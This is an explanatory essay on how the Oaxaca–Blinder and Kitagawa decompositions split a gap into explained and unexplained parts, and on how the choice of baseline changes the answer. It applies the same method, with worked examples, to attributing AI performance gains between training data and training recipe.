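# Splitting an AI performance gap between data and model: how the choice of baseline changes the answer

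## How a gap is split into explained and unexplained parts

In economics and demography, a decomposition divides the difference between two groups' average outcomes into parts with different sources. The best-known example is the gender pay gap. In a labour market where men earn more on average than women and also have more years of work experience, an analyst may want to know how much of the pay gap is associated with the difference in experience, and how much would remain between men and women with equal experience. The analyst has to choose one group as the baseline, and the answer generally depends on which group is chosen.

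Similar questions come up in artificial intelligence. One system may be more accurate than another when the two differ in both training data and model design. Or a single system may make more errors for one population than for another when the populations differ in both the mix of cases and how similar cases turn out. In either situation, we can ask how much of the gap comes from the data. Understanding the wage method first makes it easier to judge whether the choice of baseline matters here as it does for wages, because the method's arithmetic is simple and economists have argued about its interpretation for five decades.

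In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way of dividing the difference between two rates. If one town has a higher death rate than another, part of the difference may reflect an older population, and part may reflect higher death rates at each age. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, and Alan Blinder, in a separate paper the same year, did much the same for average wages using linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. Neither cited Kitagawa. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traced this history and showed that the methods coincide only when the outcome is yes-or-no, the covariates are categories, and the regression is linear. The regression version is therefore more general, and is usually called Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

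### The counterfactual mean

Let Y be the outcome and X the covariates, which are the recorded characteristics of each case. Each group has a distribution of covariates, such as how many members have two years of experience and how many have ten. Each group also has an outcome relationship, which is the average outcome for each value of the covariates. For wages, you can think of this relationship as a pay rule. Let f₁(X) be the rule for group 1 and f₂(X) the rule for group 2, and let E₁ and E₂ be averages over the members of each group.

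The method needs one quantity that nobody observes, the counterfactual mean. This is the average outcome that would result if one group's relationship applied to the other group's covariates. If group 1 is men and group 2 is women, then E₂[f₁(X)] is what women would earn on average if they kept the experience they have but the men's pay rule set their wages. The gap falls into two parts on either side of this number. In the general form that Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, give, the split with group 1 as baseline is:

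E₁[Y] − E₂[Y] = { E₁[Y] − E₂[f₁(X)] } + { E₂[f₁(X)] − E₂[Y] }

In the first pair of braces the pay rule stays the same and only the covariates change, so this is the explained component. In the second pair the covariates stay the same and only the rule changes, which makes it the unexplained component. With group 2 as baseline the counterfactual mean is E₁[f₂(X)], the average that men would earn under the women's rule, and the split becomes:

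E₁[Y] − E₂[Y] = { E₁[f₂(X)] − E₂[Y] } + { E₁[Y] − E₁[f₂(X)] }

Again the explained component comes first. Both equations are exact, since each merely subtracts and adds back a single number.

In practice the analyst estimates the counterfactual mean in two steps: fit a regression to the data of one group alone, then use it to predict an outcome for every member of the other group and average the predictions. Any kind of regression will do. The classical method uses a linear one, fₖ(X) = αₖ + βₖX for each group k, where the intercept αₖ is the outcome at X = 0 and the slope βₖ is the gain per unit of X. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the groups' average covariates. A linear regression passes through its group's averages, so the general equations reduce to the following, first with group 1 and then with group 2 as baseline:

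Gap = (μ₁ − μ₂)β₁ + { (α₁ − α₂) + μ₂(β₁ − β₂) }

Gap = (μ₁ − μ₂)β₂ + { (α₁ − α₂) + μ₁(β₁ − β₂) }

With several covariates, each product becomes a sum of products, one per covariate. The explained component is the difference in average covariates multiplied by the baseline group's slopes. The unexplained component is the difference between the two rules' predictions at the non-baseline group's average covariates.

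### A worked example

Suppose men earn $10 an hour plus $2 for each year of experience, and average 10 years of experience. Women earn $12 an hour plus $1 for each year, and average 6 years. Men's average hourly wage is then $10 + $2 × 10 = $30, women's is $12 + $1 × 6 = $18, and the gap is $12.

With the men's rule as the baseline, women with their own 6 years of experience would earn 10 + 2 × 6 = 22. Experience then explains 30 − 22 = 8 of the gap, and the remaining 22 − 18 = 4 is unexplained. With the women's rule as the baseline, men with their own 10 years would earn 12 + 1 × 10 = 22 (the two counterfactual means are equal only by coincidence). Experience then explains 22 − 18 = 4, and the remaining 30 − 22 = 8 is unexplained. Experience therefore accounts for two thirds or one third of the gap depending on the baseline, even though the data are the same and both calculations are correct.

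The four averages fit in a small grid:

| | Women's experience (6 years) | Men's experience (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Women's pay rule (12 + 1 per year) | 18 | 22 |
| Men's pay rule (10 + 2 per year) | 22 | 30 |

The gap is the difference between the top left corner and the bottom right. Moving along the top row and then down splits the gap with the women's rule as the baseline. Moving down and then along the bottom row splits it with the men's rule as the baseline. Both routes add up to the same gap, but the step along the top row contributes 4 and the step along the bottom row contributes 8.

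The two possible baselines generally give different splits of the same gap, which economists call the index number problem. Quintero and colleagues define it for the case in which the analyst knows both groups perfectly, so small samples are not the cause, and more data would not change the two answers in the example. In some data sets, a component is positive under one baseline and negative under the other.

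The four extra years that men have are worth 8 dollars under the men's rule and 4 dollars under the women's. The difference of 4 dollars is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of one factor changes when the other factor changes. In the linear case it equals (μ₁ − μ₂)(β₁ − β₂), here 4 years times 1 dollar per year. The interaction counts as explained under the men's baseline and unexplained under the women's.

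One response is to report it as a separate item. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, sets out this threefold version:

Gap = (μ₁ − μ₂)β₂ + { (α₁ − α₂) + μ₂(β₁ − β₂) } + (μ₁ − μ₂)(β₁ − β₂)

The first term, 4, is what women would gain from having men's experience under their own pay rule. The second, also 4, is what they would gain from the men's pay rule with their own experience, since they would lose 2 from the lower starting wage and gain 6 × 1 from the steeper slope. The third is the interaction, also 4, which arises only if both change together. The threefold version is more informative than either twofold version because the reader can recover both from it. But it also depends on which group it starts from. Jann gives the mirror image, which starts from the men. In the example, this gives 8 for experience, 8 for the pay rule and −4 for the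 interaction.

Neither answer is a mistake, because each averages the same pay difference over a different group. At x years of experience, the men's rule pays (10 + 2x) − (12 + x) = x − 2 dollars more than the women's, so the difference grows with experience and favours women below two years. The men's baseline averages this difference over the experience that women have, which gives 4, and the women's baseline averages it over the experience that men have, which gives 8. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, compare the two averages with the effect of a medical or social programme, which can differ between the people who took part and those who did not. On the choice between baselines, they write, "There will be no right answer", and the choice depends on which counterfactual suits the question.

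In wage studies, each choice of baseline also implies a view of fair pay. Oaxaca (2007), in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, observes that using the men's rule as the baseline implies that men's pay is appropriate and women's is too low, while using the women's rule implies that women's pay is appropriate and men's is too high. Many analysts prefer a baseline between the two, obtained by averaging or pooling the groups. Outside the labour market, there may be no such view to guide the choice. Quintero and colleagues consider two hospitals that differ in their death rates, patients and care, and see no reason to treat either hospital as the more natural baseline.

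### When the baseline does not matter

The two baselines give the same split exactly when the interaction is zero. With a single covariate and linear rules, this happens if the groups have the same average covariate or the same slope, even if their intercepts differ. Suppose the women's rule were 6 plus 2 per year of experience instead of 12 plus 1. Women would still average 18 and the gap would still be 12, but a year of experience would now add 2 for both groups, and both baselines would give 8 explained and 4 unexplained. If instead men and women had equal experience, the explained part would be zero under both baselines, and the whole gap would come from the pay rules. With several covariates, the total interaction can also be zero because large interactions of individual covariates cancel.

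For relationships that are not linear, the two baselines give the same split exactly when the difference f₁(X) − f₂(X) has the same average over both groups. This holds if the difference is constant or if the covariates have the same distribution in both groups. Equal covariate averages are no longer enough, because the average of a curved function also depends on the spread of the covariates.

Oaxaca describes a common shortcut that gives a single answer without a choice of baseline. The analyst fits one regression to men and women together, with the same slopes for both and an added indicator for being female. The coefficient on the indicator gives the unexplained part. However, the analyst has imposed the equal slopes. If the slopes actually differ, as in the example, the regression estimates a compromise slope and the results no longer show the interaction.

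### What the unexplained part contains

If the baselines agree, we know the size of the unexplained part but not what it consists of, because it is calculated as whatever remains of the gap after subtracting the explained part. Oaxaca points out that, with the men's pay rule as the baseline, one can compute it without fitting a regression to women's wages. In 1973 Oaxaca still interpreted it as a measure of discrimination, reasoning that an employer who does not discriminate would apply one pay rule to everybody.

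The unexplained part also includes the effects of everything the data set leaves out. Suppose that men with six years of experience work more night shifts than women with six years, that employers pay both the same night supplement, and that the data don't record shifts. If the supplement raises those men's average pay by 4 dollars an hour, it accounts for the entire unexplained part under the men's baseline, even though no employer has treated anyone differently. Missing data can also make the unexplained part understate the discrimination women face, as when women more often hold a valuable qualification that goes unrecorded. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which covers ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, likewise counts unobserved factors as part of the unexplained component.

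Oaxaca has some sympathy with this concern but suspects that ideology is also at work. He notes that economists apply the same method to the pay gap between union and non-union workers, where nobody calls the result "unexplained". He asks why a standard wage equation should become unreliable only when the subject is women's pay. His complaint about a double standard seems fair, but the problem remains, because an unrecorded difference between union and non-union workers would distort that estimate in the same way.

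Fortin and colleagues state more precisely what the split requires. Among people with the same recorded covariates, unrecorded characteristics must have the same distribution in both groups. Economists call this condition ignorability. It allows unrecorded characteristics to be correlated with recorded ones, as when more able people stay longer in education. It fails if, for example, the women who take paid work differ from other women in ways that working men do not differ from other men. It also fails if workers choose their group for unrecorded reasons, as they may when they join a union, or if women who expect discrimination respond by putting in less effort.

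Splitting the unexplained part further, into intercepts and slopes, gives figures that depend on where the scale of experience begins. Under the men's baseline, the 4 dollars consist of −2 from the intercepts and 6 from the slopes. If experience is counted from the fifth year instead of from zero, the rules become 20 + 2 per year for men and 17 + 1 per year for women, and women's average experience becomes 1 year. The total is still 4, but the intercepts now contribute 3 and the slopes 1. The first split is therefore not evidence that the labour market favours women at the start and penalises them later. Jann concludes that such a breakdown has meaning only for covariates with a natural zero point. A similar ambiguity affects categorical covariates, where the pieces depend on which category the analyst leaves out as the point of comparison.

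The explained part needs just as much care, because it can include the effects of discrimination. Rahimi and Hashemi Nazari (2021), in *A detailed explanation and graphical representation of the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition method*, describe differences due to observable characteristics as "acceptable and fair", but nothing in the calculation supports that. If employers pass women over for jobs that build experience, the four missing years are themselves a result of discrimination, yet the method counts the resulting loss of pay as explained. Occupation raises the same issue in actual wage studies. Including it as a covariate limits discrimination to pay gaps within occupations, while omitting it treats the whole difference in occupations as potentially discriminatory. Oaxaca notes that data on the labour market as a whole rarely show how much of that difference reflects barriers and how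 much reflects preference, so the choice of covariates in effect defines what the study means by discrimination.

For related reasons, Fortin and colleagues generally advise against interpreting either part as a causal effect. An experimenter cannot assign sex, and sex may already have affected education or occupation before the analyst records them. Holding them fixed removes any part of the effect that runs through them. The counterfactual also assumes that a pay rule would stay the same when applied to new people. Without unions, for instance, non-union wages would probably change too, so today's non-union pay rule is a poor guide to what everyone would then earn.

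## Stating which AI gap is being split, and between what

When someone says that a gap in AI performance "comes from the data", they may mean the examples that developers used to train a system, or they may mean the cases that the system later has to handle. The wage example had no such ambiguity, since the two factors were always the workers' covariates and the pay rule. With AI, we first have to establish which two averages we are comparing and what differs between them. People often confuse three questions:

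| Question | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Why does one model do worse on one population than on another? | The test populations | The model |
| Why does one system score higher than another on the same test? | Training data, recipe or both | The test |
| How would a system's gap between two user groups change under other training data or another recipe? | Training data, recipe or both | The user groups |

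The recipe is everything in a system's training except its data and compute budget. It includes the architecture (the model's structure), the objective, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters) and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

### One model on two populations

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a model that uses demographic records to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia, where its training data come from, and 61% in Maryland.

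The wage method applies directly if we replace each person's wage with the model's error on that person. Then f₁(X) is the model's average error on West Virginians with covariates X, and f₂(X) is its average error on Marylanders with the same covariates. The explained part of the nine-point gap comes from Maryland's different mix of people, which may include more of the kinds the model often gets wrong. The unexplained part comes from differences in the model's error rate between the states for people with identical records. This could happen if Marylanders of a given age and education were more likely to have a job than similar West Virginians.

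Both the explained and unexplained parts describe the test populations. Neither measures the contribution of the training data or the model's design, because the comparison involves only one model, with one training set and one design. The notation can obscure this, since X looks like data and f looks like a model. Here f is the model's error rate in a particular population, which depends partly on how employment works there.

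The training data and the model's design influence both parts, since they determine which cases the model gets wrong, but the calculation cannot separate their influence. Suppose one team trains on records that include nobody from Maryland. Another team has a few Maryland records among many from West Virginia, but leaves the person's state out of the model's inputs, so its model treats people in the two states alike and mostly follows the West Virginian pattern. The two models could make nearly the same predictions and would then have nearly the same unexplained part, even though the first team lacks data and the second made a poor design choice.

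When the unexplained part of the gap is large, Cai and colleagues suggest either collecting and labelling new data from the target population or changing the covariates. According to *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), splitting a gap into only these two parts gives a "high-level understanding" of the cause but limited guidance on how to fix the model.

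### Two systems on one test

To learn about training data and recipes, we consider four systems, one for each combination of old or new data with an old or new recipe. Let F(data, recipe) be the test score of the system trained on that data with that recipe, using the same test and compute budget for all four. We write each score with two subscripts, the first for the data and the second for the recipe, where 0 is old and 1 is new. For example, F₁₀ is the score of the system trained on the new data with the old recipe.

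The gap between the fully new and the fully old system is F₁₁ − F₀₀. As with wages, we can subtract and add back a single number. If the data change first, that number is F₁₀:

F₁₁ − F₀₀ = { F₁₀ − F₀₀ } + { F₁₁ − F₁₀ }

If the recipe changes first, it is F₀₁:

F₁₁ − F₀₀ = { F₁₁ − F₀₁ } + { F₀₁ − F₀₀ }

In both equations the contribution of the data comes first and that of the recipe second. The data's contribution has the old recipe as its baseline in the upper equation and the new recipe in the lower one. Subtracting one version from the other gives the interaction:

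{ F₁₁ − F₀₁ } − { F₁₀ − F₀₀ } = F₁₁ − F₁₀ − F₀₁ + F₀₀

The recipe's two possible contributions differ by the same amount, so the two orders agree exactly when the interaction is zero.

Suppose the four systems have these scores:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 60 | 58 |
| New data | 72 | 80 |

The gap is 80 − 60 = 20 points. If the data changes first, it accounts for 72 − 60 = 12 points and the recipe for 80 − 72 = 8. If the recipe changes first, it accounts for 58 − 60 = −2 points and the data for 80 − 58 = 22. The interaction is 80 − 72 − 58 + 60 = 10 points, which are included in the share of whichever changes second.

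The data account for either 60% or 110% of the gap, depending on whether the data or the recipe is changed first, and the recipe's contribution changes sign. Both figures for the recipe are correct. A developer who still had the old data would lose two points by adopting the new recipe, while one who already had the new data would gain eight. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives 17 points for the data and 3 for the recipe, but neither developer would see a 3-point change.

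The identity does not depend on what the two factors are. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) derives the same pair of splits for classifiers that must recognise when an input belongs to none of the classes they know. There the factors are the method for training the classifier's internal representation and the procedure that then processes its outputs. Both are part of the recipe, as the term is used here. The algebra would still hold if one of them were labelled "data", so it does not prevent a poor choice of labels.

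### A gap between user groups

For the remaining question, the outcome is itself a gap. Let G(data, recipe) be the average score for user group A minus the average score for user group B, for the system that results from that training. Replacing F with G everywhere gives

G₁₁ − G₀₀ = { G₁₀ − G₀₀ } + { G₁₁ − G₁₀ }

and the corresponding equation for the other order. Suppose the test in the example covers two groups of equal size, and the four scores break down as follows:

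| System | Average | Group A | Group B | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, old recipe | 60 | 64 | 56 | 8 |
| New data, old recipe | 72 | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| Old data, new recipe | 58 | 64 | 52 | 12 |
| New data, new recipe | 80 | 85 | 75 | 10 |

The group gap grows by 2 points from the fully old to the fully new system. If the data are changed first, data contribute −4 and the recipe contributes +6. If the recipe is changed first, the recipe contributes +4 and data contribute −2. The interaction is 10 − 4 − 12 + 8 = 2. Under both baselines, the new data narrow the gap and the new recipe widens it, even though the new recipe raises both groups' scores on the new data. A factor's contribution to average performance therefore cannot be used as a measure of its contribution to the gap between groups.

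The identity splits the change in the group gap from the old system to the new one, not the old system's 8-point gap. A claim that those 8 points are "due to the training data" is incomplete until someone names the alternative data. Switching to the new data in the example would remove 4 of the points, and some other dataset might remove all of them or none.

We could also split the 8-point gap using the method for one model on two populations. This would show how much of the gap comes from the two groups bringing different kinds of cases to the system, but not whether retraining would help.

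### Where the missing scores come from

The algebra is exactly the same as for wages, including the condition under which the baselines agree and the option of reporting the interaction separately. But the missing number has to be obtained differently. An economist can estimate it from existing records of many workers with different amounts of experience, whereas two finished AI systems provide only two scores, which are not enough to estimate it.

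In the example, someone who knew only the scores 60 and 80 could not work out the other two. They could be 72 and 58, as above, or they could be 62 with only the new data and 78 with only the new recipe. In the second case, there would be no interaction, and the recipe would account for 18 of the 20 points under both baselines. The same published results fit opposite conclusions, and more test questions would not show which is right.

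Someone therefore usually has to train the missing systems. A proposal on the funding site Manifund seeks donations for compute to train models on old and new data with old and new algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, paired each of seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with each of seven text collections from the same years. In 42 of the 49 combinations, the recipe and the collection come from different years.

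Training several recipes on one shared dataset takes less compute but fills only one row of the grid. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) did this for drafters, small models that speed up a larger model by proposing text for it to check. On one benchmark, the difference in speedup between the best and worst of four recipes was 0.85 among the released drafters and 0.23 after retraining on shared data. This is good evidence that the released drafters' training conditions had inflated the difference between recipes. However, the retraining used only one dataset as the baseline, and the difference might be larger or smaller with another.

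Sometimes nobody can build the missing system. *Counterfactual Gate-Support Decomposition* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) uses the same four-part identity to study quality filters, which discard training examples that fail some check. One of its four training sets must contain only approved examples while keeping the original mix of topics. If the filter rejects every example of some topic, as one filter for mathematics data did, no such set exists at any size. A smaller set can still keep the mix when a topic has some approved examples but too few for a full-sized set.

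When training is possible, a developer can change the dataset a recipe is trained on and hold everything else fixed, which supports a causal reading that wage decompositions generally do not. F₁₀ − F₀₀ is then the effect of changing the data, at least for that recipe, test and compute budget.

### The border between data and recipe

The grid requires every difference between the systems to count as either data or recipe, but several parts of training could plausibly count as either. Epoch AI explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the term "algorithmic progress" usually covers better data as well as better algorithms. The Manifund proposal cites an estimate that algorithmic progress, including better training data, improved language models by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that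 much of the progress people credit to algorithms comes from data. Even the major advances that Millidge counts as algorithmic, such as a late training stage on selected data, depend heavily on their datasets.

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units a language model processes. Its vocabulary comes from a body of text, so, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) notes, it carries information about text before any model training begins. The Manifund proposal nonetheless treats the tokenizer as part of the recipe.

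*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 25 single changes to tokenizers. The largest effect came from building the vocabulary from English text alone. In one comparison, this worsened average performance across 31 languages by 0.0238 bits per byte, while none of five changes to the rules for splitting text before tokenization had an effect above 0.0049. So even if an analyst counts the tokenizer as part of the recipe, its most important setting may be a choice of data.

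One way to avoid deciding whether the tokenizer counts as data or model is to give every system the same one, as *Pretraining progress is mostly data* does. Tokenizer improvements then count towards neither side. *TokSuite* (2025) instead isolates the tokenizer's effect by training 14 models that differ only in their tokenizer, because released models also differ in architecture and training data.

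**Filtering by a model.** Many developers train a classifier to score documents and keep only those with high scores, so an algorithm produces the dataset. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* counts this filtering as data, and that choice contributes to the result in its title. An analyst who wanted to credit research ideas at any stage of the process could reasonably count it as recipe.

Filtering also combines several changes. Han and colleagues point out that a filter that removes 40% of a collection might remove 5% of one topic and 95% of another. An improvement could come from better examples within each topic or from a different balance of topics. Text that a model has written is even harder to classify than text it has selected.

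The number of training tokens is tied to both the data and the model. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of compute, so with a fixed budget, doubling the tokens halves the number of parameters, which is part of the architecture. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* chooses the best balance of parameters and tokens separately for each combination of recipe and text collection, so its data effect includes the benefit of readjusting the model's size to suit the new text. The tokenizer also matters, because if two systems train on the same number of tokens, the one with longer tokens trains on more text.

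**The order of the data.** Two systems can train on exactly the same documents in different orders. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or with the highest-quality documents last. They combined each order with several learning-rate schedules. A standard schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end of training. An alternative keeps it constant and averages the last few saved versions of the model. The average scores on four benchmarks were:

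| | Decaying learning rate | Constant rate with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 46.21 | 45.29 |
| Best documents last | 45.45 | 46.95 |

The gap between the random order with a decaying rate (46.21) and the sorted order with a constant rate (46.95) is 0.74. If order counts as data, changing the order first attributes −0.76 to data and +1.50 to the recipe. Changing the schedule first attributes −0.92 to the recipe and +1.66 to data. Both contributions change sign depending on which change comes first, and the interaction is 2.42, more than three times the gap.

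If we count document order as part of the recipe, the two systems have the same data, because they train on the same documents. Data then contribute 0 and the recipe contributes 0.74, whichever baseline we choose. The index number problem disappears because both interacting factors now belong to the recipe, but the scores are unchanged. A developer who sorted the documents and kept the decaying rate would still lose 0.76 points.

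Luo and colleagues attribute the interaction to the size of the updates. With a decaying learning rate, the best documents arrive when updates are very small, so the model learns little from them. The differences in the table are small and call for some caution, but the benefit from sorting also weakens when measured by the models' loss on held-out text.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the share of curated text in the last tenth of training. This gave the best result of their four runs when the learning rate was held steady and then dropped at the end, but slightly lowered the score when the rate declined gradually throughout. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) held the amounts of web and mathematics text fixed and compared introducing the mathematics gradually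 with placing it all in a final block. When mathematics made up 10% of the tokens, the gradual approach raised the loss on mathematics text by 0.0065 under a constant learning rate and lowered it by 0.0185 under a decaying one. When mathematics made up nearly half, the advantage under decay shrank to 0.0006.

An analyst who does not want to assign document order to either side can treat it as a third factor. If the documents, their order and the rest of the recipe each have two versions, a full comparison requires eight systems instead of four, and the factors can be changed in six different sequences instead of two.

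## Choosing the baseline and checking whether it reverses the conclusion

Training all four systems in the grid still gives two answers for the contribution of the data, one for each recipe. Economists face the same problem with two pay rules and have proposed several compromises between them. Only some of these compromises make sense for AI systems, because the rationale for the others applies only to the labour market.

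### Compromises between two groups

For linear regressions, one formula covers most of the proposals. We replace the baseline group's slope with a reference slope β*, so that the explained part becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)β*, and set

β* = wβ₁ + (1 − w)β₂

where w is the weight on group 1. Multiplying this out shows that the explained part is w times the answer with group 1 as baseline, plus 1 − w times the answer with group 2 as baseline. Choosing w is therefore the same as choosing how to average the two original answers, and w = 1 or w = 0 gives one of them back.

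Reimers proposed equal weights (w = ½) in 1983 for cases where the analyst has no reason to regard either group's pay as fair. But there is usually no reason to choose one half either. Cotton argued in 1988 that underpaying one group goes along with overpaying the other, so the fair rule lies somewhere between the two groups' pay rules. Cotton weighted each group's slopes by its share of the workforce.

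In *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions* (2020), Słoczyński showed that Cotton's weights are on the wrong groups. The unexplained part under the men's baseline is the pay difference averaged over women, so Cotton's formula multiplies the average over women by the share of men. In the wage example, the pay difference averages 4 dollars over women and 8 over men. If 60% of workers are men, the average over all workers is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, but Cotton's weights give 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6. To get 6.4, we have to weight the men's rule by the share of women, because we need that rule only to fill in missing wages for women.

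Neumark, also in 1988, took the reference slopes from a single regression on both groups together. Słoczyński notes that this is the only one of these compromises based on a theoretical model of the labour market. Oaxaca and Ransom later showed that Neumark's slopes are also a weighted average of the two groups' slopes, with a matrix of weights that depends on the covariates.

Jann has a serious objection to the pooled regression. Suppose education Z raises the logarithm of wages by γ per year for everyone, and discrimination changes women's log wages by a fixed amount δ, which is negative. With F = 1 for women and 0 for men, wages follow

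ln(wage) = α + γZ + δF + error

A pooled regression that leaves out F estimates the slope on education as

γ + δ × Cov(Z, F) / Var(Z)

If men have more education on average, the covariance and δ are both negative, so the second term is positive and the slope is too steep. The education slope then includes part of the effect of being male, which moves some of the unexplained difference into the explained part. In Jann's words, "the difference in wages between men and women is explained by sex".

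The wage example with equal slopes shows the size of the error. Both original baselines give 8 dollars explained and 4 unexplained. If there are as many women as men, and experience has a standard deviation of 4 years within each group, the pooled slope is 2.2 dollars per year instead of 2. The explained part then rises to 8.8 dollars and the unexplained part falls to 3.2.

Jann's remedy is to add the group indicator F to the pooled regression. Elder, Goddeeris and Haider (2009) recommend the same in *Unexplained Gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder Decompositions* and derive how much it changes the result. Without the indicator, the unexplained part equals (1 − R²) times its value with the indicator, where R² measures how well the covariates predict which group a person belongs to. For US men and women in 2001, R² was 0.208. The unexplained gap in log wages was 0.280 with men as baseline, 0.297 with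 women as baseline, and 0.294 from the pooled regression with the indicator. The pooled regression without the indicator was meant as a compromise between the two baselines, but it gave 0.233, which is lower than either.

Including the indicator has its own drawback, which Słoczyński demonstrates: the result tends to be close to the average over whichever group is smaller. Among 460 men in a US employment programme, 87% of whom were Black, the regression gave an unexplained Black–white gap in log wages of 0.127. The gap was 0.102 when averaged over white men and 0.282 when averaged over Black men. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of at least 0.13, but they illustrate how a researcher who wanted to know how much Black men lost could get a figure much closer to the answer for white men.

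Giesecke and Jann (2024), in *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences*, applied all of these baselines to one survey of 5,462 workers. The gap in log wages was 0.205, and the covariates were education and work experience:

| Baseline | Explained part | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.090 | 44% |
| Women | 0.074 | 36% |
| Equal weights | 0.082 | 40% |
| Weights by group size | 0.083 | 40% |
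| Pooled regression without the group indicator | 0.095 | 46% |
| Pooled regression with the group indicator | 0.082 | 40% |

Again, only the pooled regression without the indicator gives an answer outside the range of the two single-group answers. The single-group answers differ here by only 0.017, with a standard error of 0.013, so a different sample of workers might have shown no difference.

### The same options for data and recipes

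In the two-by-two grid, the two recipes take the place of the two pay rules. The scores in the earlier example were 60 for the old system, 72 with only the new data, 58 with only the new recipe and 80 with both, so the data contribute 12 points under the old recipe and 22 under the new one. Any w gives a weighted average of 12 and 22.

Equal weights give 17 points. This is also the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players in a game. It averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change, and two factors have only two orders.

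Weighting by group size has no direct equivalent, because a recipe has no members. The closest option is to weight each recipe by how often developers will use it. If nine out of ten future training runs will use the new recipe, the new data adds an average of 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 12 = 21 points per run. This average would change if developers planned a different mix of recipes.

To imitate the pooled regression, we can fit a formula to the four scores with one term for new data and one for the new recipe. It gives 17 points for data and 3 for the recipe, the same as equal weights, and misses every score by 2.5 points because it has no interaction term. Leaving out the recipe term would not change the estimate for data in a complete grid, where each dataset appears equally often with each recipe. With released systems, however, it distorts that estimate badly because new data often come with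 new recipes. In the most extreme form of Jann's objection, an analyst who had only the scores 60 and 80 and fitted a term for data alone would credit the data with all 20 points.

The average of two linear pay rules is itself a pay rule that an employer could adopt, but two AI recipes usually have no such average. A learning rate can be set halfway between two others, but there is no obvious architecture halfway between a transformer and a recurrent network, which are different designs for processing text. The 17 points are therefore an average of two experiments' results, and nobody could run a third experiment to check that figure.

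Datasets are easier to combine. A developer could train both recipes on a mixture of old and new data and use that mixture as the baseline for the recipe's contribution. Suppose the old recipe then scores 70 and the new one 76. The recipe contributes 6 points. The data contribute 14, with 10 from switching the old recipe from the old data to the mixture (70 − 60) and 4 from switching the new recipe from the mixture to the new data (80 − 76). These contributions differ from the averages of 3 and 17 because a model trained on a mixture need not perform halfway between models trained on each dataset alone. The developer must also choose the mixture's proportions and total size, and both can affect the result.

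The Shapley value avoids these choices, but it depends on how the analyst divides the system into factors. Suppose we split the recipe into architecture and optimizer, and the 10-point interaction appears only when the data, the architecture and the optimizer are all new. Of the six possible orders, the data come last in two, where they contribute 22 points, and they contribute 12 in the other four. Their average contribution is 15.3 points instead of 17, even though the datasets and the four original scores are the same. This matters in practice because people disagree about where data end and the recipe begins.

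### Letting the planned change decide

Another way to choose the baseline is to ask what someone intends to change. A developer who will keep the old recipe and replace the data needs the effect of the data under the old recipe, which is 12 points in the example. The effect under the new recipe and the average of the two effects are irrelevant to that decision.

Słoczyński gives a legal example of the same reasoning. If a court finds that a firm has underpaid women and orders it to pay them as it pays men, the total shortfall is the number of women employed times their average loss. This calculation uses the men's pay rule as the baseline, and a compromise between the men's and women's rules would give the wrong total.

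Quintero and colleagues are less confident that the question being asked determines the baseline. In their hospital example, they are unsure that the two baselines represent distinct policy questions. Choosing the baseline by the question seems to work better here than they allow, at least for the unexplained part of the gap. A hospital's manager can usually change the care but not the patients who arrive. She needs to know how her patients would fare under the other hospital's care, which makes the other hospital the baseline. The other hospital's manager needs the reverse calculation. The two managers may get different answers, but they are considering different changes.

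For AI developers, the harder problem is deciding what counts as keeping the same training recipe. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a text collection called DCLM, one with stricter removal of duplicates, and repeated each run with three random seeds. At the lower of two similar learning rates, the original version gave lower loss on held-out text and higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version was better on both measures, so a small change to one setting reversed the sign of the data's contribution.

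Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the loss on held-out text by approximately

−ηa + ½η²c

Here a measures how well the step lines up with the direction that lowers the held-out loss, and c measures how sharply the loss curves upwards along the step. If dataset 1 has both a larger a and a larger c than dataset 2, it gives a lower held-out loss at learning rates below η = 2(a₁ − a₂)/(c₁ − c₂) and a higher one above it. Real training takes many thousands of steps, so this one-step calculation shows how a reversal can arise but does not predict where it will occur.

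Wang and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison gives each dataset its own best settings, because development teams tune the settings after they have chosen the data. The comparison then holds the practice of tuning fixed but lets the learning rate change. The data's contribution is the best score achievable on the new data minus the best score achievable on the old, which is the difference a developer would see. Fortin and colleagues warn against using today's non-union pay rule to predict wages in a world without unions, and holding the learning rate fixed when the developer will retune it makes the same mistake.

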